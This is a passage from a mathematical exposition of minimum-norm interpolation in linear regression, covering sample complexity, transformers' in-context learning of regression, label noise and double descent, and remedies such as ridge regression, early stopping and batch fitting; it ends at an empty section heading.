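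The argument requires a prior that does not depend on Σ. If features with high variance also tend to have large true weights, the two mirror-image targets are no longer equally likely. In the example, prior variances of 4, 1 and 1 for the three weights move the posterior mean from ŵ to (8/3, −1/3, 1/3), which is closer to the true weights. The lighter penalty on the first weight had the same effect earlier.

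A prior that favours no direction is arguably itself a strong assumption. Like the Euclidean norm, it depends on the units of each feature, so the argument for ŵ is only as good as the choice of units.

### With no bound on the true weights

The worst-case guarantee for ŵ grows with R, and the Bayesian average grows with τ². No other estimator avoids this. Foucart and Liao give a short proof for fixed inputs. All the targets w* + tz produce the same labels, so the learner returns the same estimate for all of them. If t can be any number, the distance between that estimate and the target has no upper limit.

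Mourtada proves a stronger result for random inputs with Gaussian label noise. If n is below d, every estimator's prediction error, averaged over the inputs and noise, is infinite in the worst case over all true weights. This holds even if the learner knows the input distribution and the noise variance.

The proof uses the Gaussian prior without assuming that real targets follow it. An estimator's worst-case error is at least its average error under any prior, and no estimator has a lower average error under this prior than ridge regression. The posterior still has variance τ² in each null-space direction, so the average prediction error is at least τ² times the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. That eigenvalue is positive if the inputs vary in every direction. Since the bound holds for every τ, the worst-case error is then infinite.

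With enough examples, the worst-case error becomes finite. For Gaussian inputs and n above d + 1, ordinary least squares has expected prediction error σ²d/(n − d − 1) whatever the true weights are, and Mourtada shows that no estimator has a smaller worst case. With 100 features and 200 examples, this error is about 1.01σ². The worst case can still be infinite at larger n if the features take only a few values, as genetic markers do, because the sampled inputs then have some chance of not spanning all d dimensions.

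Because the worst-case error is infinite, no finite error bound holds for all true weights, and any useful guarantee must depend on w*, for instance through its length. The error for a particular w* need not be large. With noise-free labels, the Euclidean error of ŵ is never more than ‖w*‖², the error of the zero predictor. For fixed inputs, no learner can guarantee an error of at most c‖w*‖² for any constant c < 1. In the example, the error of any fixed estimate and the squared length of (3 + t, t, −t) both grow like 3t² as t grows, so their ratio tends to 1.

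### What breaks the symmetry

The simplest kind of further knowledge is that w* lies within distance R of some vector w₀. The candidates then form a ball centred at the interpolant nearest to w₀. Gradient descent started from w₀ reaches this interpolant, which is also the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior centred at w₀. Fine-tuning a linear model is therefore the best use of pretrained weights when the learner has no information about the direction of their error.

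The learner may instead know a few directions that account for most of w*. Foucart and Liao study targets within distance r of a known subspace V. They report that, for exact labels, Binev and colleagues (2017) found that the best estimate is the interpolant closest to V. If V is the first coordinate axis in the example, that interpolant is (3,0,0), the true weights. Its worst-case error is 1.5r², which is small if the targets are close to the axis. V must share no direction with the null space, because the error along a shared direction would have no limit. V can therefore have at most n dimensions.

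Alignment with high-variance directions helps in the same way as the prior variances of 4, 1 and 1 did, but only if the learner knows which directions they are. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) shows that leaving the span still does not help when the labels follow a single high-variance direction that the learner cannot identify.

Knowing that the target is sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero, can also help a learner distinguish it from its mirror image. In the example, (3,0,0) has one nonzero weight and (1,−2,2) has three. A learner who knows that only one weight is nonzero can recover w* exactly from the two labels, because no other interpolant has just one nonzero weight. A learner who wrongly believes that the first weight is zero would get (0,−3,3), which also fits both labels but has an error of 27.

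## How much of the target n random examples recover

The minimum-norm interpolant ŵ can be a poor estimate even when it is the best available. With noise-free labels, ŵ equals Pw*, the projection of w* onto the data span, so its error is the part of w* outside that span. For isotropic Gaussian inputs, the span contains on average a fraction n/d of the squared length of w*, so the expected squared error is (1 − n/d)‖w*‖².

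In this section the labels are noise-free and the features are independent standard Gaussians, so the prediction error equals the Euclidean error. The captured share is ‖Pw*‖²/‖w*‖². The relative error is the error of ŵ divided by the error of the zero predictor, and it equals 1 minus the captured share. True outputs on fresh inputs have variance ‖w*‖², so the captured share is also the fraction of that variance that ŵ explains.

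### Why the average share is n/d

The probability density of such a Gaussian input depends only on its length. Rotating all n inputs together therefore gives an equally likely data set, and the data span is equally likely to point in any direction. It follows that the expected value of ‖Pu‖² is the same for every unit vector u. To find that value, take the d coordinate vectors e₁, …, e_d and add up their captured shares:

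‖Pe₁‖² + … + ‖Pe_d‖² = tr(P) = n.

The sum is the trace of P because ‖Peⱼ‖² equals the j-th diagonal entry of P, and the trace of a projection is the dimension of the subspace it projects onto. The d terms have equal expectations and always add up to n, so each has expectation n/d. Hence

expected ‖Pw*‖² = (n/d)‖w*‖², and expected error of ŵ = (1 − n/d)‖w*‖².

Belkin, Hsu and Xu use this symmetry in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2020) as one step in deriving the error of minimum-norm fits. In the running example, with n = 2 and d = 3, ŵ captured 6 of the 9 units of squared length, or two thirds, which happens to equal the average.

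The features don't have to be Gaussian for this average to hold. Suppose they are independent and share any distribution symmetric about zero. Swapping two features leaves the distribution of data sets unchanged, so the diagonal entries of P have equal expectations. Reversing the sign of one feature also leaves that distribution unchanged but reverses the sign of the feature's off-diagonal entries in P, so those entries average to zero. The expected value of P is therefore again n/d times the identity matrix, as long as the inputs are linearly independent.

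Averaged over data sets, ŵ is (n/d)w*, which has the right direction but is too short. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, splits the error into a squared bias of (1 − n/d)²‖w*‖² and a variance of (n/d)(1 − n/d)‖w*‖². The labels contain no noise, so the variance comes only from the random inputs. At n = d/4, the squared bias is 56 percent of ‖w*‖² and the variance is 19 percent, which add up to 75 percent.

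Multiplying ŵ by d/n removes its bias but magnifies its variance, and the average relative error rises to d/n − 1. At n = d/4 this error is 3, which is four times the error of ŵ and three times that of the zero predictor.

Nakkiran also simulated d = 1,000 with a small amount of label noise, which adds a separate error term that is largest near n = d. The averages over 50 data sets closely followed the predicted curve.

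### How much the share varies between data sets

The same symmetry gives the whole distribution of the captured share. Belkin and colleagues point out that the distance from a fixed vector to a random subspace has the same distribution as the distance from a random vector to a fixed subspace. We can therefore fix the subspace as the first n coordinate axes and let the target point in a random direction. A convenient way to produce a random direction is to draw d independent standard Gaussian numbers g₁, …, g_d. The captured share is then

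(g₁² + … + gₙ²) / (g₁² + … + g_d²).

This ratio has a Beta distribution with parameters n/2 and (d − n)/2. Its mean is n/d, as before, and its variance is

2(n/d)(1 − n/d)/(d + 2).

For d = 1,000 and n = 250, the mean share recovered is 25 percent and the standard deviation is about 1.9 percentage points, so roughly 95 percent of data sets recover between 21 and 29 percent. For d = 20 and n = 5, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 13 points. In very small problems, the mean is a poor predictor of the share that a single data set recovers. For d = 4 and n = 2, the Beta distribution is uniform, so every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

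Knowing the input distribution also lets the learner estimate the error of ŵ, which the labels alone don't bound. If the inputs are isotropic Gaussian vectors of unit variance, each label has variance ‖w*‖², so the average squared label is an estimate of ‖w*‖². Multiplying this average by 1 − n/d gives an estimate of the error. With 250 labels, the standard deviation of the average is about 9 percent of ‖w*‖².

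### How many examples a given error requires

Each additional example lowers the expected error by the same amount, ‖w*‖²/d. The 900th example contributes as much as the tenth. To bring the expected relative error down to ε, the learner therefore needs

n ≥ (1 − ε)d.

With 1,000 features, the average relative error is 50 percent at 500 examples, 10 percent at 900 and 1 percent at 990. At 900 examples, about half of all data sets still give a relative error above 10 percent. A 95 percent chance of an error below 10 percent requires about 920 examples.

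For any fixed ε, the sample complexity is proportional to d, the number of features. If the house-sparrow markers were isotropic, ŵ fitted to the 1,918 measured birds would capture about 1 percent of the squared length of the vector of 182,848 marker effects. Genetic markers that lie close together are correlated, so the law doesn't predict the accuracy on such data. It does imply that any useful accuracy there must come from structure in the markers or their effects.

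### Direction and sign

Squared error may be a stricter measure than the learner needs. Some decisions depend only on whether the output is positive or negative, and multiplying the weights by a positive number doesn't change that. What matters then is the angle between ŵ and w*. Since ŵ is the projection of w*, the dot product ŵ · w* equals ‖ŵ‖², and the cosine of the angle is

‖ŵ‖² / (‖ŵ‖‖w*‖) = ‖ŵ‖/‖w*‖ ≈ √(n/d).

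At n = d/4 the cosine is about one half, so the angle is about 60 degrees.

The angle θ between ŵ and w* determines how often the prediction has the right sign on a fresh input x. The signs of x · ŵ and x · w* depend only on the projection of x onto the plane containing ŵ and w*, and that projection is equally likely to point in any direction within the plane. The signs differ when it falls in either of two opposite wedges, each of angle θ, so the prediction has the right sign with probability 1 − θ/180°, which is two thirds when θ is 60°.

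The table gives approximate values for d = 1,000.

| Examples | Relative error | Cosine | Angle | Sign correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.10 | 84° | 53% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.32 | 72° | 60% |
| 250 | 75% | 0.50 | 60° | 67% |
| 500 | 50% | 0.71 | 45° | 75% |
| 900 | 10% | 0.95 | 18° | 90% |
| 990 | 1% | 0.99 | 6° | 97% |

The last column also applies to ranking. The difference between two fresh inputs is an isotropic Gaussian vector, so 250 examples are enough to tell which of the two has the larger output about two times in three. The first 100 examples raise sign accuracy quickly, from 50 to 60 percent, but reaching 90 percent takes about 900. The number of examples needed for a given sign accuracy therefore still grows linearly with the input dimension.

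### No algorithm does better on a random target

If the target's direction is uniformly random, no algorithm can achieve a smaller average relative error on fresh inputs than the minimum-norm interpolant's 1 − n/d.

The argument follows the examples one at a time. After k independent inputs, the learner knows the part of w* in k dimensions, and the unknown part is equally likely to point in any direction of the other d − k. The next input reveals one more component, which contains on average 1/(d − k) of the squared length still unknown. After n examples, the expected fraction still unknown is

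(d − 1)/d × (d − 2)/(d − 1) × … × (d − n)/(d − n + 1) = (d − n)/d = 1 − n/d,

because each numerator cancels the next denominator. Nothing here requires the training inputs to be random. A learner who chooses each input after seeing all the earlier labels does no better on average, since every new direction is as promising as any other.

The learner must still turn this information into predictions. Since the target's mirror image is equally likely, the best prediction for a fresh input x is x · ŵ. For any other prediction rule f, linear or not,

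average of (f(x) − x · w*)² = average of (f(x) − x · ŵ)² + (1 − n/d)‖w*‖².

The first term on the right is never negative, which proves the bound. The Gaussian prior considered earlier gives the same fraction, an error of τ²(d − n) out of an average squared length of τ²d.

The bound also applies to a learner's worst-case error over targets of a given length, since the worst case is at least as large as the average. With isotropic Gaussian inputs, ŵ has expected relative error 1 − n/d for every direction of w*, so no other algorithm has a better worst case over directions. The bound doesn't apply when the learner knows that some directions are more likely than others, as with sparse targets.

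### Transformers trained on regression problems

Experiments with transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, have measured how much of the target n examples recover. The experiments test in-context learning, in which the network receives a prompt containing n examples and a new input, and must predict the new output without any change to its parameters. Training adjusts the parameters only to reduce the squared error over many random regression problems, without specifying a minimum-norm fit.

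The bound is the lowest average error that such training can achieve. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) states the general principle that when problems come from a known distribution, the smallest average error under that distribution is a lower bound for every in-context algorithm. For noise-free linear problems with isotropic Gaussian inputs and targets, that minimum is 1 − n/d times the zero predictor's error. A network whose error is close to this minimum must also predict nearly the same values as ŵ, because the squared difference between their predictions is exactly the first term on the right in the formula above.

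Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on 32 million random linear problems with d = 20. The expected error of minimum-norm least squares falls linearly from 1 with no prompt examples to 0 with 20, and the transformer's error was comparable throughout. The transformer's error was 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40.

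Memorisation doesn't explain this. Even the best of the 32 million target vectors from training would have given an error of about 0.2. Networks trained on only 10,000 different targets did almost as well as the original, although the best of those targets would have given an error of about 0.5.

Garg and colleagues also tested directly whether the predictions follow Pw*. They fixed a prompt with 10 examples and moved the new input along a random direction. The predictions matched those of the projected target as long as the input was not much longer than typical training inputs. The researchers then computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to the new input, which is the weight vector if the rule is linear. Averaged over 1,280 prompts, the gradient pointed almost exactly along Pw* at every number of examples.

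The most informative test used new inputs orthogonal to all the prompt inputs. The examples contain no information about the outputs for such inputs, and x · Pw* is zero. The network's predictions were close to zero, so its error was close to that of always predicting zero. When the new input repeated one of 10 prompt inputs, the error was 0.001.

These tests don't rule out every alternative, since other algorithms can make similar predictions. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) therefore compared a transformer's predictions on problems with d = 8 with those of nearest neighbours, a single step of gradient descent, one pass of stochastic gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares. They also fitted a linear rule to the transformer's predictions and compared the rule's weights with those of each method. Least squares was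 the closest match by both measures. With fewer than 8 examples, the matching least-squares solution was the minimum-norm fit.

Single-layer networks behaved most like one step of gradient descent, though the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the large networks match ŵ because it minimises the average error for Gaussian targets. Their experiments with noisy labels support this, since the networks there most closely matched the ridge estimate with the penalty that minimises the average error.

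### Where the match with least squares ends

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that the networks match least squares for n below d on problems like those in training, but not that they carry out least squares in general. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) again used d = 20. The transformer's error was similar to that of least squares with fewer than 20 examples, but several orders of magnitude higher with more.

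Hill and colleagues also trained a transformer only on inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace and tested it on inputs from the other 10 dimensions. Least squares treats the two subspaces alike, but the transformer's error rose sharply. Garg and colleagues had found no such failure when they trained on all 20 dimensions and tested on 10. The procedure a transformer learns therefore seems to work only in directions its training inputs covered.

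The distribution of targets matters in a similar way. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on unit-length targets in 10 dimensions, all within a chosen angle of one fixed direction. If that angle is 15 degrees, guessing the fixed direction without examples gives a squared error of at most 0.07, while ŵ has an average squared error of 0.1 after nine examples. The random-target bound doesn't apply to targets restricted in this way, and transformers trained on angles up to about 90 degrees used the restriction to get lower errors than least squares when examples were few.

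These specialised networks did badly on targets outside their training range. Once the range reached about 120 degrees, the transformers performed much like least squares, even on targets almost opposite the central direction. The threshold stayed near 120 degrees for problems of different dimensions and for networks of 2, 3 and 10 layers. Whether the transformers match the minimum-norm fit therefore depends on how varied their training targets are.

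*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact form of this dependence for a simplified transformer, a single layer with linear attention, trained on targets that span only some of the d dimensions. With noise-free labels and very long prompts, the trained model predicts perfectly for any target in that span, including targets that never occurred in training. For a target at an angle θ to the span, the relative error tends to sin²θ, the fraction of the target's squared length that lies outside the span. This error remains even though the prompt contains enough examples to determine the target completely. Experiments with a larger, nonlinear transformer showed the same limit.

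Standard transformers need training targets that span every dimension, but this is apparently not sufficient. In experiments by Goddard and colleagues, networks trained on targets within 15 degrees of one direction failed outside that range, even though those targets spanned all 10 dimensions.

Changes of scale also cause failures. Multiplying every label by 10 multiplies the predictions of least squares by 10 and its squared error by 100. But in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), a tenfold scaling raised a transformer's squared error by a factor of 10⁸. That experiment had 20 equations for 5 unknowns, so the labels determined the answer.

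Transformers can in principle compute least squares. Bai and colleagues prove that suitable parameters exist for least squares and ridge regression, and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that computes the closed-form solution of a simple regression problem. But training may not find such parameters, and the constructions by Bai and colleagues omit the normalisation layers of standard transformers.

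Those layers account for part of the problem with scale. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained transformers on polynomials of one variable with coefficients between −1 and 1. For straight lines, the squared error was about 0.00001 on this range, but 0.6 when the coefficients ranged from −3 to 3 and 27 when they ranged from −10 to 10. They prove that normalising the last layer's output puts a fixed limit on the size of every prediction, so the network can't follow a line whose values exceed it. A network trained without this final normalisation was also accurate on the original range, but its error still grew sharply on larger coefficients.

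## Label noise, and why more samples can raise the error

With noisy labels, the minimum-norm interpolant ŵ can get worse as the number of examples n grows. With 1,000 isotropic Gaussian features, true weights of length 1 and label noise of variance 0.25, the expected error of ŵ falls to 0.75 at 499 examples, then climbs to 2.4 at 900 and 27.5 at 990. When n is close to d, an exact fit needs very large weights to reproduce the noise. Ridge regression with a suitable penalty removes this rise, and stopping gradient descent early removes most of it.

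As before, the features are independent standard Gaussians unless stated otherwise. The noise is independent of the inputs.

### The exact expected error

Since noisy labels give ŵ = Pw* + X⁺ε, the learner's error is

w* − ŵ = (I − P)w* − X⁺ε.

The first part lies in the null space and the second in the data span, so Pythagoras gives

‖ŵ − w*‖² = ‖(I − P)w*‖² + ‖X⁺ε‖².

The first term is the error that noise-free labels would also leave, and its average is (1 − n/d)‖w*‖². The second term equals εᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε. Averaging over the noise removes the products of different errors and leaves σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, which is

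σ²(1/s₁² + … + 1/sₙ²).

In the running example, with inputs (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), the squared singular values are 3 and 1. Noise therefore adds 4σ²/3 to the noise-free error of 3.

We still have to average over the inputs. The i-th diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is the reciprocal of the squared distance from xᵢ to the span of the other n − 1 inputs. There are d − n + 1 directions outside that span, so for Gaussian inputs the squared distance is a sum of d − n + 1 squared standard Gaussians. The reciprocal of a sum of k such squares has mean 1/(k − 2) if k is at least 3, and an infinite mean if k is 1 or 2. Each of the n diagonal entries therefore has mean 1/(d − n − 1), which gives the formula that Belkin and colleagues prove:

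expected error = (1 − n/d)‖w*‖² + σ²n/(d − n − 1), for n ≤ d − 2.

The expected error is infinite at n = d − 1, d and d + 1. From n = d + 2 onwards, it is σ²d/(n − d − 1), the error of ordinary least squares given earlier.

Even when the average error is infinite, the error on any particular data set is finite, because Gaussian inputs are linearly independent with probability 1 when n is at most d. The average diverges because nearly dependent inputs occur often enough and cause large enough errors.

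### Where the small singular values come from

For large n and d, the squared singular values of X lie roughly between (√d − √n)² and (√d + √n)². With d = 1,000, this range is about 468 to 1,730 at n = 100 and about 2.6 to 3,800 at n = 900. The noise error along a direction with singular value s is σ²/s², so the directions with the smallest singular values contribute most of the noise error.

Nakkiran explains the small values by adding one example at a time. Let x be the new input, y its label and r = (I − P)x the part of x outside the current data span. The new fit has to correct the prediction for x without disturbing the old ones, and it does so by moving along r:

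new ŵ = ŵ + (y − x · ŵ) r/‖r‖².

This vector lies in the enlarged span and fits every label, so it is the new minimum-norm interpolant. With noise-free labels, y − x · ŵ equals r · w*, and the update adds the part of w* that points along r. With noise, this difference also contains the new label's error and the error that old noise causes in the prediction for x. The update divides both errors by the length of r.

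The squared length of r averages d − n. It is about 900 after 100 examples but only 10 after 990, because by then nearly all of a new input lies in the span of the old ones. Suppose a learner has seen the input (1,0,0) and then receives (1,0.1,0). Here r is (0,0.1,0), so an error of 0.1 in the second label changes the second weight by 1.

### When another example does harm

Each new example lowers the expected null-space error by ‖w*‖²/d. Subtracting the noise terms for n and n + 1 examples shows that it also raises the expected noise error by

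σ²(d − 1) / ((d − n − 1)(d − n − 2)).

The benefit is the same for every example, while the harm starts at about σ²/d and grows without limit. They balance when d − n is about dσ/‖w*‖, so the best number of examples below d is close to

n = d(1 − σ/‖w*‖).

If σ is smaller than ‖w*‖, the expected error at the best number of examples below d is about ‖w*‖² − (‖w*‖ − σ)². If σ is at least ‖w*‖, that best number is essentially zero.

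The table shows the expected errors for d = 1,000, ‖w*‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.25.

| Examples | Null-space error | Noise error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 499 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 750 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 2.27 | 2.37 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 27.50 | 27.51 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 1,335 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

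Nakkiran uses the term "sample-wise double descent" for this pattern, in which the error falls, rises and then falls again as samples are added. Starting from 499 examples, a learner would need 836 more before plain least squares had a lower error than it does at 499.

The zero predictor has error 1 throughout the table. Hastie and colleagues work out when ŵ beats it, in the limit of large n and d with a fixed ratio. Let S be the signal-to-noise ratio, ‖w*‖²/σ². If S is at most 1, ŵ is worse than the zero predictor at every n below d. If S is greater than 1, ŵ is better only when

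n < d(1 − 1/S).

When n exceeds d, least squares beats the zero predictor only if n > d(1 + 1/S). In the table S is 4, so the zero predictor has lower error than least squares when there are between about 750 and 1,250 examples.

These limits don't require Gaussian features. Hastie and colleagues assume only that the features are independent, with mean zero, unit variance and a finite moment of order slightly above four. They also prove that the noise error has the same limit for some features produced by a random one-layer neural network, even though those features are not independent.

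Even a little noise can produce a high peak. In Nakkiran's simulation with 1,000 features, ‖w*‖ was 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, so S was 100. By the exact formula, the expected error falls to a minimum of 0.19 at 899 examples, then rises to 1.11 at 990. With noise-free labels, the error at 990 examples would be 0.01.

More data can make ŵ worse on typical data sets, so the rise in average error is not due only to a few bad ones. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (Li, Xie and Wang, 2020) derives the approximate distribution of the error at finite n and d. For d = 100 and each n from 1 to 200, the paper gives a band that contains the error with 95 percent probability. For some pairs of sample sizes below 100, the band for the larger sample lies entirely above the band for the smaller one.

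### Missing features act as noise

Perfectly measured labels can cause the same problem if the learner lacks some of the relevant features. If the features are independent Gaussians, what the missing features add to each label is independent of the observed features. It therefore behaves exactly like label noise, and the effective noise variance is σ² plus the squared length of the vector of weights on the missing features.

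Belkin and colleagues use this to study how the error changes with the number of features instead of the number of examples. In one case, the true rule has 100 features, ‖w*‖² is 1, σ² is 0.04 and the learner has 40 examples. The learner fits a random subset of the features and sets the other weights to zero. By their formula, the expected error is about 1.7 with 20 features, infinite with 39 to 41, about 1.5 with 60 and 0.63 with all 100. Beyond the peak, each extra feature reduces the effective noise and moves the problem further from the peak.

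Using every feature is best here, as it is whenever the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 100/59. This depends on choosing the features at random. If the learner could add features in order of the size of their true weights, the error would be lowest with no more features than examples.

### Ridge regression with the right penalty

The simplest remedy for the peak is to discard examples. In the table, fitting only 499 of 900 examples would reduce the expected error from 2.37 to 0.75. Ridge regression can do better because it uses all the data but relies less on the weak directions.

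Since ridge regression shrinks the part of ŵ along vⱼ by the factor sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + λ), the expected noise error along vⱼ falls from σ²/sⱼ² to

σ²sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + λ)²,

which is never more than σ²/(4λ), however small the singular value. In exchange, ridge regression misses a fraction λ/(sⱼ² + λ) of the true weights along vⱼ, where ŵ misses none.

The best penalty follows from the Gaussian prior used earlier, which gives each true weight a variance of τ². If the noise is Gaussian too, the posterior density of a candidate w is proportional to

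exp(−‖y − Xw‖²/(2σ²) − ‖w‖²/(2τ²)).

This is a Gaussian density in w, so its mean is also its highest point, which we find by minimising ‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖². This is ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ². Under this prior, no estimator has a smaller average squared error than the posterior mean. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, 2018) point out that the same λ is the best ridge penalty even if neither distribution is Gaussian, because the average error of ridge regression depends only on their means and variances.

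The average squared length of the true weights under the prior is dτ², so the penalty is

λ = dσ²/‖w*‖² = d/S,

with ‖w*‖² standing for that average. For the table's values it is 250.

For isotropic Gaussian inputs, the result holds without a prior. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that for any fixed w*, this one penalty minimises the expected error at every sample size. Random inputs already make every orientation of w* relative to the data equally likely, which is the only property of the prior that the calculation needs. The minimum is the average over data sets of

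σ²/(s₁² + λ) + … + σ²/(s_d² + λ),

where each of the d − n null-space directions has singular value zero.

More data can't raise this error. An additional input x adds xxᵀ to XᵀX. The added matrix is never negative in any direction, so none of the ordered values s₁², …, s_d² can fall, and no term in the sum can rise. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the same for every fixed penalty larger than the best one. The result also follows from the fact that, on average under the prior, the posterior mean is at least as good as any other rule, including one that ignores the new example.

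An extra example never lowers the singular values in either method, but the error of ŵ does rise because the pseudoinverse and ridge regression treat a singular value of zero differently. A new example turns one zero into a positive number, often a small one. The pseudoinverse multiplies the noise in a direction by 0 when the singular value s is zero, but by 1/s as soon as s is positive. For ridge regression, the corresponding factor s/(s² + λ) rises smoothly from zero.

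For large n and d, the limit that Hastie and colleagues derive for tuned ridge regression gives a simple equation for the relative error e:

1 − e = (n/d) × Se/(1 + Se).

Without noise, the last factor is 1 and e equals 1 − n/d, as before. With S = 4, e is about 0.92 at n = d/10, 0.64 at n = d/2, 0.43 at n = 900 and 0.39 at n = 990. The error of ŵ at n = 990 is 27.5. Tuned ridge regression also beats the zero predictor when ŵ can't. For example, the relative error of tuned ridge regression is about 0.62 at S = 1 and n = d.

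The guarantee that more data doesn't hurt depends on the noise being equally strong for all inputs. Nakkiran and colleagues give a counterexample with two features. With probability 0.98, the input is (1,0) and the label is 1. Otherwise, the input is (0,1) and the label is 20 or −20 at random. The best penalty is near zero for the first feature and very large for the second, but ridge regression applies the same λ to both. With the best λ for each sample size, the expected squared error on fresh noisy labels is below 8.157 with one example and above 8.179 with two. Noise in the fresh labels contributes 8 to each figure, so the part of the error that the learner can control rises from below 0.157 to above 0.179.

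For Gaussian features with unequal variances, Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that tuned ridge regression still never gets worse with more data. They checked a sufficient condition numerically in many cases and proved the result for a modified penalty that depends on the covariance matrix. In their experiments, tuning also largely removed the peak in nonlinear models, including image classifiers built on random features and convolutional networks of increasing width.

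### Stopping gradient descent early

Gradient descent from zero reaches ŵ only at the end of training. After k steps of size α, the part of the estimate along vⱼ is

1 − (1 − αsⱼ²)ᵏ

times the corresponding part of ŵ. Strong directions converge quickly and weak ones slowly, so stopping early shrinks the directions that carry most of the noise. For small steps, the factor is close to 1 − exp(−tsⱼ²), where t = kα is the total step length.

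Gradient descent stopped at time t resembles ridge regression with penalty λ = 1/t. Ali and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, the Euclidean error of gradient descent with very small steps is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, for any inputs and any w*. If the learner instead chooses t and λ to minimise the average error under the prior, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.22.

For the table's case of 900 examples, the best ridge penalty of 250 corresponds to a total step length of 1/250. The largest squared singular value is about 3,800, so a step size of 1/3,800 is safe, and about 15 steps reach that total. Converging to ŵ would take thousands of steps. If the learner stops at the best time, the expected error is at most about 1.22 × 0.43 = 0.53, compared with 2.37 after full convergence.

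Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, show that under the same prior, early stopping never quite matches tuned ridge regression except in trivial cases. They recommend running gradient descent on an objective that includes the penalty. If λ is at least as large as its best value, the average error then falls with every step, so there is no need to find the right stopping time.

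The comparison changes when the prior favours some directions. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) compares gradient descent with ridge regression on individual problems, with arbitrary feature variances and true weights. It assumes that the features are independent after suitable rotation and rescaling, and that the signal-to-noise ratio has an upper bound. For every such problem and every λ, gradient descent stopped at a suitable time has at most a constant times the prediction error of ridge regression. The constant depends on the bound on the signal-to-noise ratio and may be larger than 1.69.

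The reverse is false, because ridge regression shrinks the weights along high-variance directions more than necessary. Along a direction with ts² = 10, ridge regression with λ = 1/t fails to recover 1/11 of the true weight, or about 9 percent, while gradient descent fails to recover exp(−10), or 0.005 percent. This matters when the true weights lie mostly along high-variance directions. In one family of problems that Wu and colleagues analyse, the error of ridge regression falls no faster than n^(−0.8) even with the best penalty, whereas gradient descent achieves about n^(−0.89).

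Gradient descent and one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example for only one update, can each be much better than the other on some problems. Wu and colleagues construct a case in which one-pass stochastic gradient descent does better. One feature has variance n^(−0.9) and a true weight of n^(0.45), so it contributes a variance of 1 to the labels. At least n² − 1 other features have true weights of zero and equal, tiny variances that add up to about 1.

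Ordinary gradient descent reuses the same examples, so the model can gradually fit part of each label using the irrelevant features. Together, these features act like a ridge penalty of about 1, while the relevant feature has a squared singular value of about n^(0.1). Even at convergence, gradient descent therefore misses a fraction of about n^(−0.1) of the relevant weight, and its prediction error is at least of order n^(−0.2) at any stopping time. In a single pass, updating the irrelevant features' weights on one example hardly affects the prediction for the next, because the values of these features in different examples are nearly orthogonal. The prediction error is then of order log(n)/n or less.

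This can happen even with noise-free labels. The earlier result that ŵ minimises the average error still holds, because it assumes a prior that favours no direction, whereas here the true weight lies along the one high-variance direction. Wu and colleagues prove that when the variances fall quickly and without sudden drops, as in a power law, gradient descent stopped at the right time has an error at most a constant factor larger than the single pass's.

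### Combining fits to small batches

A learner can also avoid the peak by fitting small batches of examples separately. If each batch has b examples, with b much smaller than d, each fit is far from the point where the number of examples equals d. But averaging the fits doesn't work, because each one is on average only b/d times the true weights, so their average stays close to the zero vector.

*Batches Stabilize the Minimum Norm Risk in High-Dimensional Overparametrized Linear Regression* (Stein Ioushua, Hasidim and colleagues, 2023) instead treats the n/b batch fits as new inputs and fits a second minimum-norm interpolant to them. Each batch fit ŵⱼ then needs a label, which should be close to ŵⱼ · w*. Since ŵⱼ is a weighted sum of the inputs in its batch, ŵⱼ · w* is the same weighted sum of their noise-free labels. Using the observed labels in place of these gives ‖ŵⱼ‖², which the learner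 can compute.

The second fit has only n/b equations in d unknowns, so it amplifies noise much less. It also uses fewer directions, but they point more towards w* than the original inputs did. For the table's problem with 900 examples, their upper bound on the error for large n and d is about 0.62 with batches of five, compared with 0.75 from discarding 401 examples and 0.43 from tuned ridge regression.

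The method suits data spread over many machines, since only one vector and one number per batch must be sent to a central server. But it needs a reasonably strong signal. When S is below about 1.83, the batch size that minimizes the paper's bound grows without limit, and the peak in the error returns. When S is below 1, the method does worse than the zero predictor. Multiplying the estimate by S/(1 + S) corrects both problems.

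If all the training inputs are orthogonal, the batch method returns ŵ for any batch size. Its advantage therefore comes partly from the overlap between inputs in different batches, which also causes the small singular values of X.

### Detecting the peak and choosing the penalty

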